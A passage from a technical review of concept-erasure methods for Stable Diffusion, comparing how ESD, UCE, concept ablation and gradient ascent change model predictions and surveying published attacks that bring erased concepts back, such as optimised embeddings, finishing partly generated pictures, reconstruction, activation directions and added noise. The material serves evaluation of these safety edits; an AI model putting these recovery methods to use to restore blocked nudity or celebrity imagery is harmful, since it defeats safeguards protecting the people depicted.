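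Shi and colleagues compared the internal activations of a UCE model with "cat" erased to those of the original model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time, and measured how each feature differed between cat prompts and matching dog prompts. When both models received identical noisy images, noise levels and text vectors, the median feature kept between 3% and 13% of its original contrast, depending on the layer. These features were selected because they had weakened, so the figures don't describe the whole network. The ranking of features also depended heavily on the input. When each model followed its own sampling path instead, only two to four of the ten top-ranked features in each layer were the same.

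Neither study includes the null prompt. The closest thing to a test is a set of example images from Hong and colleagues. They turned real photographs of nude people into noise by running a deterministic sampler in reverse, then denoised the result with edited models, using either the concept's prompt or the null prompt. Their own model, trained with λ = 0, removed the nudity in both cases. ESD and concept ablation did not, even with the null prompt.

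The result for λ = 0 shows that training only on a concept's prompt can change the model's predictions without a prompt. The loss used there probably magnifies this effect because it fixes the difference between the edited model's conditional and unconditional predictions. If the unconditional prediction moves κ times as far as the conditional one, the conditional prediction has to move 1/(1 − κ) times the intended distance to compensate. At κ = 1/2, the unconditional prediction moves by the full intended shift, twice as far as it would with a frozen training target such as ESD's.

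The result for ESD and concept ablation suggests that their unconditional predictions stayed largely intact, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the edited model is used for both noising and denoising, accurately reversing the noising returns the original picture whatever the model has learned.

There seems to be no published measurement of how far ESD, concept ablation or UCE moves the unconditional prediction on images of the erased concept. A test would take little compute. It would add the same noise, at several levels, to real pictures of the concept and of unrelated subjects, then run the original and edited models once on each noisy image with the null prompt. The test should measure how much the edit increases the error in predicting the added noise, because the distance between the two models' predictions doesn't show whether the new one is worse. If the edit removes the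 concept, the error should rise a lot on pictures of the concept at intermediate noise levels and hardly at all on the unrelated pictures. If the edit redirects the concept, the error should hardly rise on either. A model trained from scratch without the concept would show how large an increase to expect from full removal.

### When spillover amounts to removal

The weights an edit changes limit its effect on the null prompt. Tuning the target's word embeddings can't affect that prompt. UCE can only replace the null prompt's text vectors with slightly different ones, and the same is true of tuning W_k and W_v by gradient descent, as in concept ablation. ESD-x can change more, because it also trains weights on the image side of cross-attention. ESD-u and full tuning could in principle destroy the ability to denoise any picture. They are also the most likely to have removed something, because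 they do wide damage.

But removal requires the unconditional prediction to change for pictures of the concept and stay the same for the rest, which is different from damage that spreads, as the two-component example shows. Suppose the unconditional prediction moves half as far as the target prompt's on every noisy image. The table gives the clean values that the null prompt then implies for two half-noised points, one from the centre of the concept at 3 and one from the centre of the harmless component at −2.

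| Unconditional prediction | Point from the concept | Point from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | −2.00 |
| With half of ESD's shift, η = 1 | 2.91 | −4.50 |
| With half of an anchor edit's shift | 1.71 | −3.25 |
| Complement (removal) | 0.50 | −2.00 |

Spillover from ESD barely changes the concept, because g is close to zero where the concept is clearly visible, but it badly distorts everything else. An anchor edit, here with the harmless component as the anchor, impairs the concept but moves harmless points just as far. A real network won't spread the change this evenly, and its errors could fall more heavily on the concept than they do here, so the measurement is worth making.

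If the null prompt's prediction moves by half of ESD's shift at η = 1, it equals the prediction that ESD specifies for the concept's name. Sampled without a prompt, such a model would produce the concept 0.3% of the time instead of 10%. Someone who saw only these unprompted images would conclude that the concept was nearly gone, but the model would still restore a half-noised picture of the concept almost perfectly.

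## What tests of edited models show

If the three losses only change how a model responds to a concept's name, the concept should return when the model receives either a noisy picture that already shows it or a different conditioning signal, such as a text vector that the loss never covered. The concept should return less often after gradient ascent, which makes the network worse at denoising pictures of the concept.

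### What exact edits would do with an unfinished picture

The two-component example quantifies the first prediction. The original model starts from noise with the concept's prompt and stops when the signal level reaches m. A second model then finishes the picture with the same prompt. The table gives the share of results that end above 0.94, where a clean point is more likely than not to belong to the concept. Sampling is deterministic and uses no guidance.

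| Model that finishes the picture | Takes over at m = 0.2 | Takes over at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% |
| Anchor edit, null prompt as anchor | 33% | 73% |
| ESD, η = 1 | 11% | 58% |
| Anchor edit, other component as anchor | 3% | 33% |
| Trained without the concept | 3% | 33% |

The last two rows match because both models predict the noise as if every image came from the component at −2. A test that keeps the concept's name in the prompt therefore gives the same result whether the concept was removed or its name was redirected to an anchor that excludes it. The results would differ with the null prompt, where all three edited models would score 33% and 73% because their unconditional prediction hasn't changed, while the model trained without the concept would stay at 3% and 33%.

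The bottom row also shows a problem for any test that starts from half-noised pictures. A model that has never seen the concept still completes one in three of these pictures as the concept, because they still contain some information about it.

### Pictures that the original model began

Lu and colleagues ran this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ten objects and three artists' styles. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. They also ran several other tests on the same models. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

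| Test | Unedited | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name alone | – | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Finishing a picture after 5 steps | 78.0 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| Finishing a picture after 10 steps | 78.0 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| Filling in a masked picture | 77.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| Optimised text embeddings | – | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 0.6 |
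| Extra noise during sampling | – | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts, by name | – | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.2 |

The results after 10 steps fit the predictions well. The picture is still mostly noise at that stage, with m only about 0.2 in Stable Diffusion's usual schedule. Yet UCE and ESD-x models, which almost never produce the concept when prompted with its name, finish it in more than half of the pictures. Models edited with gradient ascent almost never do.

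UCE's figure is especially informative because Lu and colleagues used an empty guiding concept, which makes the null prompt the anchor. If such an edit reached its target, the concept's name would have the same effect as an empty prompt, and the model would finish the picture with its unconditional prediction. A real UCE edit may keep some guidance towards the concept, so the test measures the unconditional prediction imperfectly, though more closely than the ESD results do. In the example, ESD also scores lower than an edit anchored to the null prompt, because ESD's target keeps pushing away from the concept until the concept is plainly visible.

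An edit that acts only through the concept's name should lose its effect as the picture becomes clearer. ESD-u matches this prediction less well than UCE and ESD-x do. Between 5 and 10 steps, recognition rose by 19 points for UCE and 17 for ESD-x, but by only 4 for ESD-u. ESD-u may have removed part of the model's ability to denoise the concept. General damage doesn't explain the smaller rise, since ESD-u and ESD-x models did about equally well on unrelated concepts. The ESD edits were fairly light, with 200 training steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, compared with 1,000 steps at 1e-5 in the original ESD paper.

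Gradient ascent did much more harm to unrelated concepts, which its model drew recognisably in only 52.2% of images. This general damage must explain some of the model's failure to finish pictures of the target, but it is too small to explain a fall from 78.0% to 3.2%. The model seems to have also lost something specific to the target concept.

Lu and colleagues define removal in their published abstract as reducing the "unconditional likelihood" of generating the concept. But they report on their project page that the concepts came back with the original prompt, so the completion test measures the edited model's prediction for the concept's name. A model could fail this test and still have an intact unconditional prediction.

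A model that resists one kind of test may not resist another. STEREO is a method that trains against prompts found by an adversarial search. With optimised embeddings, the erased concept was recognised in only 6.3% of its pictures. When it had to finish partly generated pictures, the concept appeared in 3.2% of those it continued after 5 steps, but in 21.2% of those it continued after 10.

### Information that comes from the test

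One objection to these tests is that they put the concept into the model and then find it there. This applies strongly to the masked pictures, where a mask of 225 by 225 pixels on a 512 by 512 picture left about 81% of the original visible, and the classifier judged the whole picture. Even the gradient-ascent model scored 61.7%, only 16 points below the unedited one. The test barely separates the methods, and its high scores are weak evidence of what any of them retained.

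CLIP scores for the masked area alone avoid part of this problem. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u. By this measure, ESD-u restored less of the concept in the masked area than gradient ascent did, which reverses their order in the completion test.

The objection is weaker against the completion test. All the edited models received partial pictures from the same original model, after the same number of steps, so the information in those pictures can't explain why UCE finished 62.1% of them and gradient ascent 3.2%. The gradient-ascent model is a rough control, showing that a model can still draw other things and yet fail to finish most of these pictures. A better control would be a model trained from scratch without the concept, because its general ability would be undamaged.

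Differences between methods are therefore more reliable evidence than the absolute figures. UCE's 62.1% is about four fifths of the unedited model's score, but that doesn't mean UCE leaves four fifths of the model's knowledge in place.

### Other text, including a test of concept ablation

Lu and colleagues did not test concept ablation, but Pham, Marshall and colleagues had included it among the seven erasure methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They optimised new text embeddings on example pictures of the erased concept, without changing the edited model's weights. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier or a celebrity detector recognised the concept.

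| Concepts and prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, by name | 77.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Ten objects, optimised embedding | – | 60.1 | 59.4 | 45.5 |
| Two celebrities, by name | 90.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Two celebrities, optimised embedding | – | 60.7 | 62.3 | 76.6 |

Concept ablation resisted best on objects and worst on celebrities, possibly because of the anchors. The anchor images were of kangaroos for objects and of middle-aged people for Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Turning a chain saw into a kangaroo probably takes a larger change to the network than turning one face into another.

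Pham and colleagues recovered objects in 60.1% of images from ESD-u models, whereas Lu and colleagues recovered concepts in only 31.8%, even though they trained ESD for fewer steps than its original paper did. The two studies tested overlapping but different sets of concepts and used different search settings. A low score can therefore result from a weak search even when the model still retains the concept.

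Negative prompting is a useful comparison because it doesn't change the weights, so the model still has the concept. With an embedding search adapted to negative prompting, recognition reached 76.2%, nearly the unedited model's 77.9%. The three edited models fell 16 to 31 points short of that. They may have lost part of the concept, or the edit may only have made a suitable embedding harder to find.

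The search for an optimised embedding uses pictures of the concept, so it might create the concept rather than recover it from the model. Pham and colleagues ran two controls. They trained small models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one without zeros, and tried to make both draw a zero. They also compared film characters that appear many times in Stable Diffusion's training data with characters that appear rarely or never. The search worked much worse for the missing digit and the rare characters. These results are example images, so they don't give a rate to subtract from the 45% to 60% for objects, but they make it unlikely that the search created all of those objects from nothing.

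Embeddings found with edited models also produced Van Gogh's style in the original model. Pham and colleagues take this as evidence that erasure merely remaps the concept to other tokens, but a pure remapping would have the opposite result. UCE's edited model is the original model applied to text vectors multiplied by a matrix M. If M had moved Van Gogh to a new location in text space, an embedding at that location would produce something else in the original model, which has no M. An embedding that works in both models more likely lies in a part of text space that the edit hardly changed.

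Pham and colleagues suspected that all these methods perform some form of input filtering, and asked why such different techniques would do this. ESD, concept ablation and UCE all have objectives with a narrow reach, which could explain it for these three.

Light fine-tuning, which makes small updates to the weights, can also bring a concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that it often did so in tests of six methods, including ESD and UCE. One of the paper's two tests trains on a few reference pictures. Ordinary models can learn new subjects the same way, so that test alone can't show that the concept was still in the model.

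### Reconstructing a picture that the user supplies

Image editing is a practical case in which the input picture contains the concept. In *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested UCE, MACE and Moderator on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a different model to generate 50 pictures for each of nine concepts, including nudity, Grumpy Cat and six celebrities. They then had the edited models turn each picture into noise and back into a picture with an empty prompt.

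The edited models reconstructed the pictures about as well as the unedited model. For Grumpy Cat, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) was 0.03 in every case. A celebrity detector still gave scores above 0.8 for the reconstructed celebrities. UCE therefore clearly fails to protect an image-editing service.

The result is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because a model that accurately reverses its own noising returns the original picture regardless of what it has learned. The same problem weakens the reconstructions by Hong and colleagues as evidence. Das and colleagues themselves describe the noise as carrying a strong imprint of the input picture.

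The figures fit this explanation. For Angelina Jolie, the pixel error was 82.20 with the unedited model and 47.78 with both UCE and MACE. Removing knowledge of her face shouldn't improve the reconstruction, nor should two different edits give the same error to two decimal places. Das and colleagues suggest that the edits fail because they depend too heavily on the text prompt. UCE's objective supports that suggestion, but almost any edit would fail this test.

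*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) treats the same problem more carefully by examining how unusual the starting noise has to be for an edited model to produce a given picture. The two-component example shows why this is a sensible question. With the null prompt, the original model reaches the concept's centre at 3 from a starting value of 1.64, while a model trained without the concept reaches it only from 5, a value that standard Gaussian noise almost never produces.

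Rusanovsky and colleagues examined nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and, for Van Gogh, concept ablation. Models edited with each method closely reproduced pictures of the erased concept. The researchers measured how far the starting noise for those pictures was from ordinary Gaussian noise, and divided this by the same distance for everyday photographs. A large ratio would suggest successful erasure. The highest was 2.49, for ESD used to erase parachutes, and many edited models scored close to the unedited one.

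Comparing the results with those for everyday photographs improves on reconstruction alone, but the test can still miss traces of the picture. It relies on the likelihood of Gaussian noise, which depends only on the noise's overall length. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 values, so it could contain a clear trace of the picture and still have a normal length, and the test would count it as ordinary noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues also had no model that had never learned the concept, so the ratio that full removal would give is unknown.

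### Directions from the original model's activations

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published a test that changes the edited model's activations instead of its text or starting picture. They first used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond less to the concept after an edit. They then built a fixed direction from the original model's values for those features and added it to the edited model's activations while it generated pictures of scenes not used in the earlier steps.

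The results vary widely between concepts. The table gives the percentage of test images that passed a strict detector threshold.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Monet's style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 |

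Random directions built from the same values never scored above 6% in these rows. Across the whole study, the chosen directions recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 concept-method combinations that Shi and colleagues could test. They succeeded in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects. For all thirteen concepts, the ESD-u score was no higher than the ESD-x score. Like the completion test, this suggests that ESD-u makes a deeper change.

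The table probably overstates how well the directions work, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the procedure and show, for each combination, the one that did better on the test images. They describe this part as exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for the UCE model with "cat" erased, only 7 of 48 passed the threshold, compared with none of 48 for random directions. Some successes were incomplete, with cat fur but no cat, or bicycle frames repeated across the picture in place of the person in the prompt. Human raters found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 sampled images from the cat model, compared with 1 of 20 for a random direction.

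The zeros for Monet don't prove that the style was removed either. A simpler direction, the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the style, did bring back Monet's brushwork.

The objection about supplied information applies strongly to this test. The random directions show that adding an arbitrary direction isn't enough. Directions for the wrong concept averaged only 4%, compared with 40% for the right ones, so the content of the direction matters. But neither control can separate knowledge stored in the edited model from knowledge supplied by the direction, since the right direction comes from a model that knows the concept. Adding it could even produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues accept that the edited model may be building the concept from what the direction supplies. The classifier-guided test on the project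 page of Lu and colleagues has the same problem, because a classifier trained to recognise the concept steers the sampling.

### More noise and nothing else

Lu and colleagues tested edited models by adding extra random noise during sampling, with the concept's name as the prompt. This test is the least open to the objection that the test itself supplies the concept, because it uses no picture of the concept, no optimised text and no activations from the original model. Random noise contains no information about churches or parachutes, so the ability to draw them must come from the edited model. The concept appeared in 21.9% of images for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent.

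The percentages are hard to interpret because CLIP chose the most concept-like of 24 images for each prompt. When prompted with the concept's name, an ESD-x model produces the concept 3.6% of the time, so if 24 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 58% of cases even without the extra noise. The attempts aren't independent, because failures to erase tend to cluster in certain concepts, so it's hard to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of choosing the best image. The test is still good evidence that the ability survives, since selection can't find a church that the model is unable to draw, but it doesn't reliably show how often that ability would appear.
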